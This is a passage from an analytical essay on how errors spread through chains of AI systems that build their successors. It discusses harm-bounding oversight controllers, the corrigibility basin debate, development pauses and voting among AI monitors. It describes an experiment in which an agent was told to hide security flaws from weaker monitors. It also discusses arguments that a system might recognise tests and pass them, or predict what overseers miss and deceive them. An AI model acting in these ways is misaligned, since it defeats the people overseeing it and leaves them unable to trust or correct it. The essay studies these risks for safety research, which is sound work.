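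average harm ≤ α + ((L − λ₀)/η + 1)/n.

With L = 2, λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.1, the last term is 21/n, which is 0.21 after 100 steps and about 0.02 after 1,000. In the long run, the average harm is therefore at most α. This limit holds even if an opponent chooses the situations, and no overseer has to understand the agent's plans.

The proof requires someone to observe the harm after each step, and a baseline action that is harmless in every situation. The overseers' scores must also distinguish every other action from the baseline, because an action with no penalty remains attractive to the system however cautious it becomes.

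Overman and Bayati show that some of these requirements can be relaxed. If reports of harm arrive up to D steps late, the bound rises by only D/n. Random mistakes in the reports matter less over time, provided they average out. But if the reports can be wrong by up to σ in a consistent direction, the average harm may stay σ above the target forever. If nobody notices any of the harm, the rule makes things worse, because every apparently harmless step lowers λ by ηα until the overseers have no influence left.

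Harm that the overseers can barely see also takes more caution to prevent. Suppose a harmful action is more useful than the baseline by 1. If the overseers' scores for the two differ by 0.5 in total, a caution level of 2 is enough to rule the action out. If they differ by only 0.01, it takes a caution level of 100, and the last term of the bound rises from 21/n to 1,001/n.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three solutions to each problem, and about half the time the researchers secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged each solution after seeing it alongside four random files from the project. With a target of 5%, flawed solutions got through on 5.0% of problems, compared with 55.0% without oversight. But oversight also reduced the share of problems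 solved from 29.0% to 14.3%, not much more than the 12.0% the system would have solved by always choosing the least thorough solution.

The controller could meet its target because the researchers had planted the flaws and knew each time whether one had got through. Developers rarely have that knowledge when they choose a successor system, whose faults may appear much later or never. The bound is also useless for short chains, since 21/n is still above 2 after ten links. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that a method that controls a long-run average is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. The method makes most sense within a single link, where a system takes thousands of small actions and people can find out afterwards which ones did harm.

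### Correction has to outpace the chain

Even accurate measurements can do damage if they arrive late. Suppose model 1 is too bold by 0.10, each model inherits its predecessor's boldness unchanged, and the staff adjust every new model by the full error they last measured. If that measurement comes from the new model's predecessor, one adjustment removes the error. But if testing is so slow that the latest measurement comes from two generations before the predecessor, the staff keep correcting an error they have already removed. Model 4 is about right, model 6 is too timid by 0.20, model 11 is too bold by 0.40, and the swings keep growing.

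Gentler adjustments would stop these swings, but with a gain above 1 they may not keep up with the growing error. A standard stability calculation shows that if the staff always subtract a fixed fraction of the last error they measured, they can control the error only if the gain is below 1 + 1/D, where D is the delay in links. With a gain of 1.2, no fraction works once the delay reaches five links. Staff who knew the gain exactly could forecast the present error and correct that instead, but gains are hard to estimate from a few links.

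The delay is best counted in new links formed before a correction arrives, so developers can shorten it by testing faster or building more slowly. If a flaw takes 60 days to show up and a new system starts helping to build its successor every 20 days, the flaw may have influenced three more generations by the time anyone sees it. Millidge points out that AI developers have an advantage over rocket engineers because they can pause the process between rounds for as long as they need.

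In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposes legislation that would make such a pause compulsory as part of a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A qualified agency could extend the wait. With a 60-day wait, developers would have time to find the flaw in the example before it reached the next generation.

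Anthropic has started with more limited measures. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will try a 14-day wait for each model that advances the frontier. It also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and the model's alignment.

Critics consider these waits far too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks, though the ranges are very wide. Lifland welcomes the idea but thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects to the 14-day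 wait. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely capable AI. The 14-day waits would then total only twelve weeks.

Twelve weeks is a short time to solve alignment, but a shorter wait could stop a particular flaw from spreading if tests can reveal the flaw quickly enough. Two weeks could work well for flaws that show up in the first few days of use. For a flaw that no existing test can detect, even 90 days would be useless unless researchers spent them inventing a better test.

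Detection may be getting harder. The AI Security Institute calls an AI system monitorable to the extent that monitors can catch it doing something undesirable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports that in the institute's pre-release tests of leading models, many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The decline affects oversight by AI systems as well as by people, because developers typically use one leading AI agent to monitor another, according to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

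In the chain with a gain of 1.2, where the staff remove half of the error they can see, the effective gain is 0.6 if they see all of the error, 0.9 if they see half, and 1 if they see a third. If they gradually see less of it, errors that were shrinking can therefore start to grow, even though the staff still remove half of what they see.

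## Aiming at the previous system or at the original overseer

In most of the chains described so far, each system takes its standard from the one just before it. Control engineers have studied this arrangement since the 1970s in lines of automatically driven cars. Each car uses radar to measure the gap to the car ahead and adjusts its speed to keep that gap at, say, 5 metres. If one car slows down briefly, every car behind it has to react, and the disturbance may fade or grow as it moves down the line.

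Seiler, Pant and Hedrick (2004), in *Disturbance Propagation in Vehicle Strings*, proved that some disturbances must grow as they pass down a line of cars, however engineers tune the controller. The proof assumes identical cars that follow a linear rule, so twice the gap error produces twice the response. It also assumes that each car measures only the distance to the car ahead and aims for the same gap at every speed. The controller acts on the car's acceleration, which changes its speed and then its position.

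Part of the reason is arithmetic. A car's gap error is a weighted sum of the earlier gap errors of the car ahead. Under these assumptions, a constant error passes down the line in full, so the weights add up to 1. A steadily growing error passes down the line without lagging, so the weighted average of the delays must be zero. Since no car can react to an error before it happens, that average can be zero only if some of the weights are negative. For example, a weight of 1.1 on the error one second ago and −0.1 on the error eleven seconds ago meets both conditions. If the car ahead was 1 metre too close eleven seconds ago and 1 metre too far back one second ago, the next car is now 1.2 metres too far back.

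So a single car can enlarge an error. To show that the growth repeats down the line, Seiler and colleagues consider errors that oscillate. Let T(ω) be the factor by which each car multiplies an error of frequency ω. They use the result that

∫ ln T(ω)/ω² dω ≥ 0,

where the integral covers all frequencies from zero up. The logarithm is negative at frequencies where errors shrink and positive where they grow. Cars cannot follow very fast oscillations, so the logarithm is negative at high frequencies and must be positive somewhere else. Tuning can move the growth to other frequencies but cannot remove it. In their worked example, the worst oscillation takes just under 7 seconds per cycle and grows by 21% at every car, so ten cars later it is almost seven times as large.

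The problem disappears if every car also receives the leader's position by radio. When the cars in the example give equal weight to the leader and the car ahead, each factor halves. The worst falls from 1.21 to 0.605, so less than 1% of an oscillation remains after ten cars. Seiler and colleagues prove that disturbances anywhere in such a line have a limited effect, however long the line. Watching the car behind as well as the car ahead does not solve the problem. For a broad class of controllers that weight both neighbours equally, the line's sensitivity to disturbances still grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of cars.

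### Which conditions matter

Letting the gap widen with speed can also stop the growth, but it takes up more road space. Cleverer control rules do not help much. *Towards a comprehensive impossibility result for string stability* (Farnam and Sarlette, 2018) extends the impossibility to nonlinear rules and to cars that exchange messages with a few neighbours. In the proof, each car is pushed slightly harder than the one ahead. The cars in the middle of the line then all measure the same slowly changing gaps, so they all react in the same way, which does not correct the gaps. Only cars near the two ends measure anything different, and their messages move just a few cars per time step. In a longer line, the gaps can therefore go wrong for longer before any useful signal arrives. The proof assumes that all cars follow the same rule and measure only positions and speeds relative to one another,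 so it does not apply to cars that know their own absolute speed.

Errors may grow even where growth is avoidable. Commercial adaptive cruise control generally lets the gap between cars widen with speed. Yet in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) found that all seven 2018 car models they tested amplified disturbances. When seven identical cars followed a leader, a 6 mph disturbance grew to 25 mph, at which point the last car's system switched itself off.

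Sending out the leader's position has drawbacks too. Every car needs a highly accurate and immediate measurement of its position relative to the leader, and *Optimal distributed control for platooning via sparse coprime factorizations* (2015) points out that wireless links add delays. In *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles*, Massow, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) do without the leader's position. They accept that disturbances grow and limit the length of the line instead. Each car adds one to a count it receives from the car ahead, and when the count passes a maximum, that car switches to a gap that widens with speed. Developers of AI systems could similarly have people directly judge a system after every few links.

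The theorem does not apply to AI. It depends on the physics of acceleration and on errors that oscillate over time, whereas no known law forces a model to enlarge the errors it inherits. The strong models studied by Burns and colleagues often reduced them. The measurement problem does carry over, however. If each model is slightly bolder than the last, a developer who compares only neighbouring models will find the same small difference at every link, and will need a fixed reference to detect how far the chain has moved.

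But the leader's position is a number that a radio can transmit, whereas a system has to infer people's intentions and may misread them. Suppose each system sets its aims halfway between its predecessor's aims and its own reading of what the staff want, then adds a fresh error of 0.01. The gain is 0.5, so if the readings are accurate, the error settles at 0.02, as before. But if every system misreads the staff by 0.10 in the same direction, the error settles at 0.12, because the chain converges on what the systems think the staff want.

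Unlike a car, an AI system might also have a reason to tamper with its receiver, and the receiver might work less well as the system becomes more capable.

### Christiano's argument for a basin

Christiano's argument in *Corrigibility* depends on the same choice of target. An agent will generally prefer to build other agents that share its preferences. If model 2 in the tax example slightly overvalues confident answers, it will prefer that model 3 overvalue them as well. The distortion then persists from one model to the next, and it may get worse if the models also pass on their values inaccurately.

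A corrigible agent prefers to build agents that share the overseer's preferences, even if its own preferences still differ. It does not need to know exactly what the overseer wants, because a rough idea is enough to tell that the overseer would like that idea to become more accurate. Model 2 might therefore be wrong about how much doubt the staff want to see, yet still try to make model 3 less wrong.

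Christiano argues that agents with many different initial errors will therefore all work toward the same place. Developers would only have to get "close enough" for the first system to be corrigible, and each system would then want its successor to be more corrigible as well as more capable. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than on a balance beam, because the ravine's slopes guide a stray step back to the path.

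The argument also applies to iterated amplification, in which a group of copies may end up with different values from its members. As long as this drift is too small to destroy corrigibility, the group should keep trying to notice and correct it. This partly answers Yudkowsky's worry about groups of well-meaning parts, because the group does not have to get everything right. But the group itself still has to be corrigible, and Yudkowsky doubted that well-meaning members could ensure that.

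Christiano warns at the start of *Corrigibility* that it is rambling, and calls its argument "not at all formal". He has no doubt that some small changes to a mind would stop it from moving toward corrigibility, so developers would have to design agents whose likely successors all keep moving toward it. Corrigibility that a system learns from examples may also fail in unfamiliar situations, like anything else it learns. Christiano thinks the best remedy is adversarial training, in which developers search for situations that make a system misbehave and train it on them.

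It is also unclear how a system would become corrigible. Christiano expects corrigibility to follow from serving the overseer's short-term preferences, since people usually want to be able to correct their machines. Such a system would switch off when asked because its overseer wants it to, without needing a special mechanism. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *0. CAST* (2024) that corrigibility will not emerge automatically in this way, and he wants it to be the system's only goal. Most goals give a system a reason to protect them from change, but a system whose only goal is to keep its overseer able to correct it should accept changes to that goal too. Almost-corrigible systems would then help people make them fully corrigible.

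Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, present the basin as a hypothesis. They propose training models of 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters to be corrigible, then checking whether the trait survives further training for capability and long periods of operation. They leave whether it survives self-modification, the case closest to a chain, as a long-term question. When Robert Wiblin interviewed Harms in October 2025, essentially no one had tested the idea, so support for a basin rests almost entirely on argument.

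### What a corrigible system would have to know

Christiano's argument requires a system to recognise that it is imperfect, which is much easier than finding its actual flaws. This awareness gives the system a reason to ask questions and accept corrections, but does not show it where those flaws are. Jeremy Gillen's *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (December 2025) illustrates the difficulty with human psychology. People follow habits without knowing that they would reject them on reflection. They may also have desires that they have never considered because they had no means of fulfilling them. A system with similar flaws could be entirely honest and still not report them, because it would not know about them.

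Another danger is that a system stops expecting to be wrong. Suppose a model is unsure whether the staff want bold or cautious answers, and each correction it receives is four times as likely if they want caution. If the odds start even, 15 corrections bring them to about a billion to one in favor of caution, and later corrections hardly matter. If the staff then change their minds, the model may at first treat their new instructions as mistakes.

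A reader of Gillen's essay thought this concern exaggerated, arguing that strong contrary evidence should lead a good reasoner to suspect it has missed a possibility and look for new explanations, as people would if the sun stopped rising in the east. Gillen replied that such a system accepts correction only for a limited number of updates, while corrigibility is meant to keep a system correctable even if its designers made mistakes. The reader answered that the deference would run out only if people kept making unreasonable demands. This seems right for ordinary changes of mind, but it assumes that the system interprets corrections properly, and model 2 can dismiss any number of cautious scores if it has learned to treat them as the work of tired staff.

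A system that detects an error also needs evidence about which way to correct it. Model 5 may aim at what the staff want, but if all its evidence about them comes from model 4's scores, it has no new information about that target. The cars in a line get the missing information by radio. Christiano assumes an overseer who remains involved and can supply fresh judgements, though a chain is meant to need those judgements less often.

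Christiano expects smarter systems to predict their overseers' wishes better, but a system that can predict every objection can also predict what the overseer will fail to notice. Gillen considers an agent that seeks the approval of an overseer it imagines. If the imagined overseer does not become more sophisticated as the agent does, the agent will be able to fool it easily. If the agent consults the imagined overseer only when the real one knows more than the agent, it will stop doing so once it is capable enough. If the agent imagines the overseer in great detail, including their blind spots, it can avoid everything they would catch while still doing things they would reject on reflection.

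Yudkowsky has a related fear that a system which seems corrigible while it is less capable than people might reconsider corrigibility as it becomes more intelligent, and start to behave in extreme ways. Christiano replies that corrigibility would be part of how the system reasons, not an explicit principle it could reconsider. This is possible, but it makes corrigibility harder to check, because people can inspect a stated principle more easily than a disposition spread throughout a system's reasoning.

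The image of a basin can also obscure the difference between closeness in behavior and closeness in design. A model may behave almost exactly like a corrigible one, yet removing its last flaw may require a different architecture. The next step toward the bottom of the basin would then mean building a largely new system, which could land far from the bottom.

### Whether the overseer is a good target

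A perfectly corrigible chain would still inherit the overseer's mistakes. Wei Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, points out that an overseer and a corrigible AI together form an agent whose preferences may be a distorted version of the overseer's true preferences. People may give too much weight to the ideology of their time, avoid arguments against their moral beliefs, or reward others for sounding certain. They may also be careless about new dangers, such as messages that an AI has optimised to persuade them. These mistakes don't count as steering error, so the outcome could be bad even if steering error were zero.

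Dai concludes that corrigibility is safe only if human values have their own basin of attraction, so that people who start with distorted values move toward better ones. But such a basin would also help a system that learned people's values directly and acted on them. That system would not need to learn the values exactly either, which would remove one of Christiano's reasons for preferring corrigibility.

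The researcher Abram Demski, commenting on the essay, guessed that the basin is broad if people are careful in the right way, though very thin in some directions. Demski imagined a system that works out human values roughly as people do and keeps checking its own reasoning for mistakes. This could succeed if the system removed mistakes faster than it introduced them. Each successor would aim at the same abstract target, what people would value after more reflection. If each system instead built its successor from its own current best guess, the chain would follow a random walk.

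In the linear model, with the random error of 0.05 per link from the earlier example, a random walk typically ends up 0.5 from its target after 100 links. If every system also corrects half of the inherited error by aiming at a shared target, the typical error settles at about 0.06. This correction requires the systems to have some way to tell where the target is, and reflection doesn't let them measure it directly. Dai doubted that humanity would be careful enough, and estimated that at most three people were working full-time on such questions in relation to AI.

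Another commenter defended Christiano, arguing that each system in an ordinary chain of self-improvement refers to its predecessor, while every system in a corrigible chain refers back to the same people. Those people may be confused about their values, but the commenter thought it would be strange if a long series of increasingly capable systems all studied them and made the same mistake. This defence works if the systems' misreadings are independent, but not if they all err in the same direction, as with the shared misreading of 0.10. The commenter acknowledged one serious exception, in which the AI systems change what people want.

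This influence can occur without manipulation. A third commenter described people who grow up in a society that AI helped build and then correct the AI according to opinions they formed there. Each step could seem reasonable to the people alive at the time, yet the process might have several stable end points, some of them terrible by present standards.

Even a weak influence on the staff's wishes would remove the fixed reference. When each system sets its aims halfway between its predecessor's and the staff's, with a fresh error of 0.01, the total error settles at 0.02 as long as the staff's wishes stay the same. If those wishes also move a tenth of the way toward the current system's aims at every link, the distance between the staff and the newest system settles at about 0.017, so a test that compares them would give a slightly better result. But both keep moving away from what the staff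 originally intended, and after 100 links the newest system is about 0.18 away. The drift never stops, because nothing in the process pulls the aims back toward the staff's original wishes. Keeping a record of the staff's early judgements would help to reveal the drift, though people would then have to decide which changes were drift and which were improvements.

Dai was not convinced that corrigibility protects against this kind of mistake. Some people think it does because it keeps options open, whereas a system that acts on its best guess about human values might make that guess permanent. Dai argued that an overseer with a bad attitude to their own errors could also make those errors permanent through a corrigible AI, and that if a system had learned people's values explicitly, someone could at least inspect what it had learned.

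### When testing has nothing left to work on

Even if people know what they want, the basin helps only if someone keeps finding flaws to fix. Gillen argues that this process will run out of "fuel" before it reaches the important flaws. A shipbuilder who can test only on a lake before the ship spends ten years at sea can make up for much of what those tests miss. They can estimate the greatest stress from ocean waves, work out how strong each part must be, and test the parts one at a time. They can also allow for rust and human error, and design inspections that catch wear early.

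For an AI system, the equivalent of ten years at sea is helping to run perhaps ten large research projects. By then it has designed improvements to itself with engineers' approval, learned to avoid its common mistakes, and thought hard about why it does what it does. Researchers have no theory, like those for waves and rust, that predicts how this will change its behaviour. Their easiest repair is to train against each bad behaviour they see, but this may leave its cause in place.

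One reply is that developers could lead a system through each change in conditions slowly, while looking for situations that make it misbehave and training it on them. Gillen expects this to fail with a system that is already a better researcher than people. If such a system discovers that it would rather not be corrected, it may recognise the tests and pass them. Further training may also remove the evidence of the problem without fixing it.

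Several readers thought there should be a middle stage where a system starts to notice something wrong with its aims and still wants to tell people. Gillen agreed this could happen, for example when an agent gradually comes to know more than its overseer and reports the change. But Gillen thought most cases were more abrupt, because a person who examines a habit usually decides at once whether to endorse it. One reader answered that people often lose their religion in stages, with long periods of growing doubt. Gillen accepted the comparison, in which developers are like a pastor who tries to catch the doubts in time, and conceded that this sometimes works.

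Whether developers learn of the system's doubts depends largely on how long the middle stage lasts compared with the time between tests. If doubts build up over three months and developers test the system every week, they have about twelve chances, but they may have none if the system settles the question in one afternoon. Nobody has measured how long this stage lasts in AI systems whose aims are changing, and human deconversion is a weak guide to it.

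Reading a model's written reasoning might help developers notice problems sooner. Gillen doubts that this will be enough, since a flaw the system hasn't yet discovered can't appear in its reasoning. Current models can also plan a whole paragraph before writing the first word, so a future system might consider the consequences of writing a thought down before it does so. Gillen mainly expects that the written reasoning will produce some ambiguous warnings, and that developers will retrain the system until the warnings stop and then give it more freedom than they should. The AI Security Institute's evidence that leading models are becoming harder to monitor makes this more plausible, though it doesn't show that developers would respond so carelessly.

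Gillen accepts that catching each flaw improves the odds, but thinks developers need to estimate where the risk will level off before they choose this route. To make that estimate, Gillen proposes imagining in detail how a system might work, listing the faults that would pass every available test and then cause trouble under the new conditions, and judging how likely each one is. After doing this for several possible ways AI might work internally, Gillen concluded that the route is "near guaranteed to fail".

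That conclusion depends heavily on the guesses behind it. If five independent hidden flaws remain and each has a 20% chance of causing disaster under the new conditions, the chance of at least one disaster is 67%. If each has a 2% chance, it is about 10%. Gillen admits that a deliberate search for flaws may turn up many implausible ones, but adds that people tend to overlook mechanisms they did not intend. One reader pointed out that the list must contain separate flaws, not just separate events that could reveal the same flaw. For example, twenty different storms might all break a ship at one bad weld, and repairing that weld would prevent all twenty failures.

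Another reader thought the fuel need not run out, because increasingly capable systems could do more of the alignment work themselves. On this view, the chain would converge as long as people and AI made progress on average and people checked the AI's help carefully. Gillen answered that the limit is people's ability to correct the course, not the amount of labour. More research by AI would solve this only if it gave people better ways to recognise hidden flaws, and those findings would be the hardest for people to check.

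Gillen reports some success in persuading Harms and Seth Herd, who had both been more hopeful. Herd, who had earlier defended a version of the basin, now agrees that "there really isn't much of a basin". Herd thinks a system of roughly human ability could still be very useful while it believes itself aligned, partly by helping people guess how its successors might go wrong. But it could turn against people as soon as it discovered that it wasn't aligned. Herd still works on aligning language models because companies are building them, and because so much is uncertain that fairly small improvements in method might determine whether alignment succeeds.

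Herd also suggested that an optimist might object that the ocean may not be so different from the lake, and that a ship built to twice the necessary strength would survive. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* gives one reason for this optimism. It argues that an AI does not have to share people's long-term goals to be safe. It needs to reject opportunities for rogue behaviour, and only in the dangerous situations it actually meets, which is much less demanding than having the right values under all conditions. In a chain, though, each more capable system will meet opportunities that its predecessor never had, so developers would have to meet this requirement again at every link.

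Gillen sees one way the process could end well. The engineers, or the AI agents working with them, might realise that they can no longer find and repair flaws well enough, and push for a pause and for research into AI designs whose beliefs and desires people can read and verify. Corrigible systems should be willing to support this, but they would have to recognise the problem while people could still act on their warning.

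## Voting and redundancy between links

A developer can also protect a link without knowing which errors to look for. In the tax example, the staff could train three versions of model 1, have each judge whether an answer from model 2 is good, and go with the majority. If each version errs with probability ε, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only when at least two err together. The chance of that is

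3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³ = 3ε² − 2ε³,

or about 3ε² when ε is small. An error rate of 1% falls to about 0.03%.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how much redundancy can help in lectures he gave in 1952 and published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics*. He asked whether a machine can be reliable if all its parts sometimes fail. According to *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025), he guessed that it can, because animal brains carry out long chains of computation with noisy parts. One of his examples is an unprotected memory cell with a small chance of flipping at every cycle. If that chance is 1%, the cell is right only 57% of the time after 100 cycles. Von Neumann worried more that such a machine's answers would end up unrelated to the question than that they would be wrong.

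In his analysis, the part that counts the votes can fail too. If it fails with probability v, and each of its three inputs is wrong with probability ε, then

next error = v + (1 − 2v)(3ε² − 2ε³).

If the vote counter's failure rate, v, is below 1/6 and the starting error is below one half, repeated voting brings the error to a stable level slightly above v. For example, if the counter fails 8% of the time, the error settles at about 11%. If v is 1/6 or more, the error climbs to one half, however small it was at the start. Votes with more inputs can tolerate a higher failure rate, and with five inputs the limit on v rises to about 23%.

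Protecting a whole machine is harder, since the limit of 1/6 assumes that the three inputs fail independently and ought to agree. Von Neumann could not arrange this for every part of an arbitrary network, and his proof required parts that fail less than 0.73% of the time. The number of parts in his construction was also multiplied by about three with each extra step, reaching roughly 59,000 for a chain of ten. He called this impractical and turned to a method that sends each message along many parallel lines. He assumed throughout that parts fail independently, though he noted that it would be much more realistic to let their failures depend on one another.

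### Christiano's three agents

Christiano applied the idea to AI in 2016. In iterated amplification, one answer may depend on ten decisions by copies of a model. If each decision has a 1% chance of being bad, and one bad decision spoils the answer, the answer has about a 10% chance of being bad. After a few rounds, failure could become almost certain even if the initial risk is tiny. Christiano therefore wanted to add a step called reliability amplification, which makes failures rarer before the next round multiplies them.

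In his model of failure, an agent either means well whatever it is asked, with probability 1 − ε, or is an adversary, with probability ε. Three agents talk, each proposes an action, and each then votes for all the proposals it approves of. The system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes. Two adversaries could outvote the third agent, but the chance that two of the three are adversaries is only about 3ε².

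A single adversary is much more likely, with a chance of about 3ε. If the system picked one of the three proposals at random, the adversary would win a third of the time and the risk would be back at ε. The benefit therefore depends on whether well-meaning agents can recognise good actions. If a lone adversary wins with probability q, the total risk is about 3qε + 3ε². With ε = 1% and q = 10%, the risk falls to 0.33%, which is a useful reduction but still about ten times the risk under an ordinary majority vote. Christiano regarded a reduction to the order of ε² as the best case, and expected the risk in general to fall only by a constant factor.

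Ordinary redundancy also relies on a question having one right answer. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks among them at random. Three agents will usually give three different answers, and if the well-meaning ones cannot agree on which good answer to choose, the risk of a bad answer stays at 1%. The problem is worse in tasks with several steps. An agent may choose its first move as part of a plan, and if the others adopt that move and the agent later fails, they cannot continue the plan. To avoid this, the agents would have to develop a shared plan that any of them could continue.

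Checkers that judge one proposal at a time avoid some of this difficulty. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol (2026) had six copies of a model vote on each output, and generated a new one unless at least four approved. On a maths problem where a user insisted on a wrong answer, the failure rate fell from 62% to 15.6%, at 6.6 times the cost. On a test of whether a customer service bot would reveal a password, it fell from 22% to 3.2%. The method doesn't require good outputs to match one another, but some good output must win approval more often than any bad one. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this when the number of possible outputs is enormous.

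Christiano's scheme also needs agents of roughly equal ability. In a discussion between two people and a malicious superintelligence, the superintelligence would probably have far more influence than its one vote gives it. It could also sway the choice between the other two proposals toward whichever has a flaw too subtle for people to notice. Criticising one another's proposals also leaves agents less time to think about the task.

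These costs mean that voting makes the group less capable, and Christiano gave a condition for when it is worth it. Let each round of capability amplification raise capability by Δ′ and multiply the failure rate by R′. Let each round of reliability amplification lower capability by Δ and divide the failure rate by R. Keeping the failure rate steady then takes log R′/log R rounds of reliability amplification for every round of capability amplification, at a cost of Δ × log R′/log R. The chain gains capability overall only if this cost is less than Δ′, which means

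Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R.

For example, if R′ is 10 and R is 3, each gain in capability requires about 2.1 rounds of voting, so each round must reduce capability by less than about 48% of that gain. Christiano thought this condition was plausible but far from certain. He also noted that the reliability of the people involved and of the training method limits how low the failure rate can go.

A reader objected that voting does harm on questions where an agent is more likely to be wrong than right. If three agents each err independently 60% of the time, their majority errs 65% of the time. Christiano replied that he was treating failure as a property of the whole agent, and that failures on particular inputs were a separate problem that needed its own solution. This keeps his argument consistent, but the mistakes measured in language models depend heavily on the question.

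### A vote at every link

Combining the growth in risk with a vote produces a threshold error rate, below which errors shrink from link to link and above which they grow. As an illustration only, suppose each link multiplies the chance of failure by 10, and a vote among three independent copies follows. An error rate of ε then becomes about 3 × (10ε)², or 300ε². A rate of 1/300, about 0.33%, stays the same, but this fixed point is unstable. A chain that starts at 0.2% falls to 0.12% after one link and 0.04% after two, while one that starts at 0.5% rises to 0.75% and then 1.7%. With five copies, the threshold rises to about 1%.

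Voting may also introduce failures, as von Neumann's counters did. If each vote adds a fresh error of 0.05%, a chain whose error starts below about 0.27% settles near 0.06%. If the fresh error is above 1/1,200, or about 0.08%, the chain's error has no low level to settle at and grows from any starting point.

Failures do less damage if a failing system gives no answer instead of a wrong one. Three copies then fail only when none of them answers, so ε becomes (10ε)³ and the threshold rises to 3.2%. In *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents*, Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik (2026) analyse much larger networks, in which some agents handle parts of a task, such as the steps of a proof, and others check whether the parts fit together. They prove that such a network has a recovery threshold, but assume that every answer an agent gives is correct. They leave out confident mistakes and correlated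 failures, which are the main concern in a steering chain.

Suppose now that a share c of failures hits all copies at once. The vote cannot remove those, so the rule becomes

next error = 10cε + 300ε².

If c is 5%, the threshold drops to 0.17%, and the chain that recovered from a starting error of 0.2% now gets worse. Once c reaches 10%, even the smallest starting error doesn't shrink. More copies would reduce only the second term. In general, if a link multiplies the risk by m, voting can work only if the shared part is below 1/m.

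A majority vote can still be reliable when the voters' errors are correlated. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that their shared circumstances make each voter more likely to be wrong than right. If the shared circumstances make a question harder but still leave each voter right more than half the time, the vote still converges on the truth, though more slowly.

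*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in good conditions, voting can keep a very long task free of errors. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, which takes over a million moves with 20 disks. For each move, the system collected answers from fresh calls to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, until one answer led all others by three votes. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong at random, such a vote picks the wrong move about once in a billion times, which leaves a risk of about 0.1% over the whole puzzle. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

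Every voter was the same model, so the success depended on its mistakes being random. In two trial runs on 10,000 sampled moves, the model got no move wrong both times. Meyerson and colleagues also discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, since their errors were more likely to coincide. The puzzle has a single correct next move, and the instructions told the model which strategy to follow. By contrast, a model that misjudges whether a tax answer admits enough doubt will probably misjudge it again if asked a second time.

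### How often models fail together

Running one model several times usually adds little on questions of judgement. When *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) used models to predict how individual people would vote, Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of them. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 verdicts from 28 models on factual claims, maths solutions, programs and common misconceptions. They assumed that each verdict depends on whether a hidden score falls above or below a cutoff, and estimated the correlation between two judges' scores. The median correlation was 1.00 for repeated runs of one model, and the average was about 0.6 for openly available models from different families.

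Li and Hai also derive what a correlation of this kind does to a very large panel. If each judge is right with probability p and every pair has correlation ρ, the majority's error never falls below

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. With p = 80% and ρ = 0.6, an unlimited number of judges would reduce the error from 20% only to about 14%.

The same formula can replace the three independent voters in the illustration. A link raises the error from 0.2% to 2%, and even an unlimited panel then reduces it only to 0.4%, twice where it started. The threshold below which errors shrink falls to about 0.06% in this model. Errors below it still shrink because causes strong enough to mislead most of the panel also become rare. With a constant share c of 10% or more, errors never shrink. The choice between these descriptions matters a great deal for a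 chain, but benchmarks on which models often fail provide little evidence about which one fits, since the failures that matter most should be rare.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides a rough estimate of the shared part. Kohli tested nine models from seven developers on how pairs of sentences relate to each other. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the majority label counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The average model was wrong on about 325 items, so roughly 16% of its errors were on items that all nine got wrong. In the illustration, that would be enough to rule out recovery from any starting error. However, the language questions were deliberately difficult and many were ambiguous, so the figure may not apply to other kinds of failure.

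Kohli uses the correlations to calculate how many independent votes a panel is worth. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, the number is k/(1 + (k − 1)r). With r = 0.39, nine judges are worth about 2.2 votes, and adding more similar judges could never raise that above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

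Panels with redundant votes vary in whether they outperform their best member. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product labels and estimated that together they were worth only 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel beat each individual judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), however, a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model alone scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so most of the vote's errors were on questions that some model had answered correctly.

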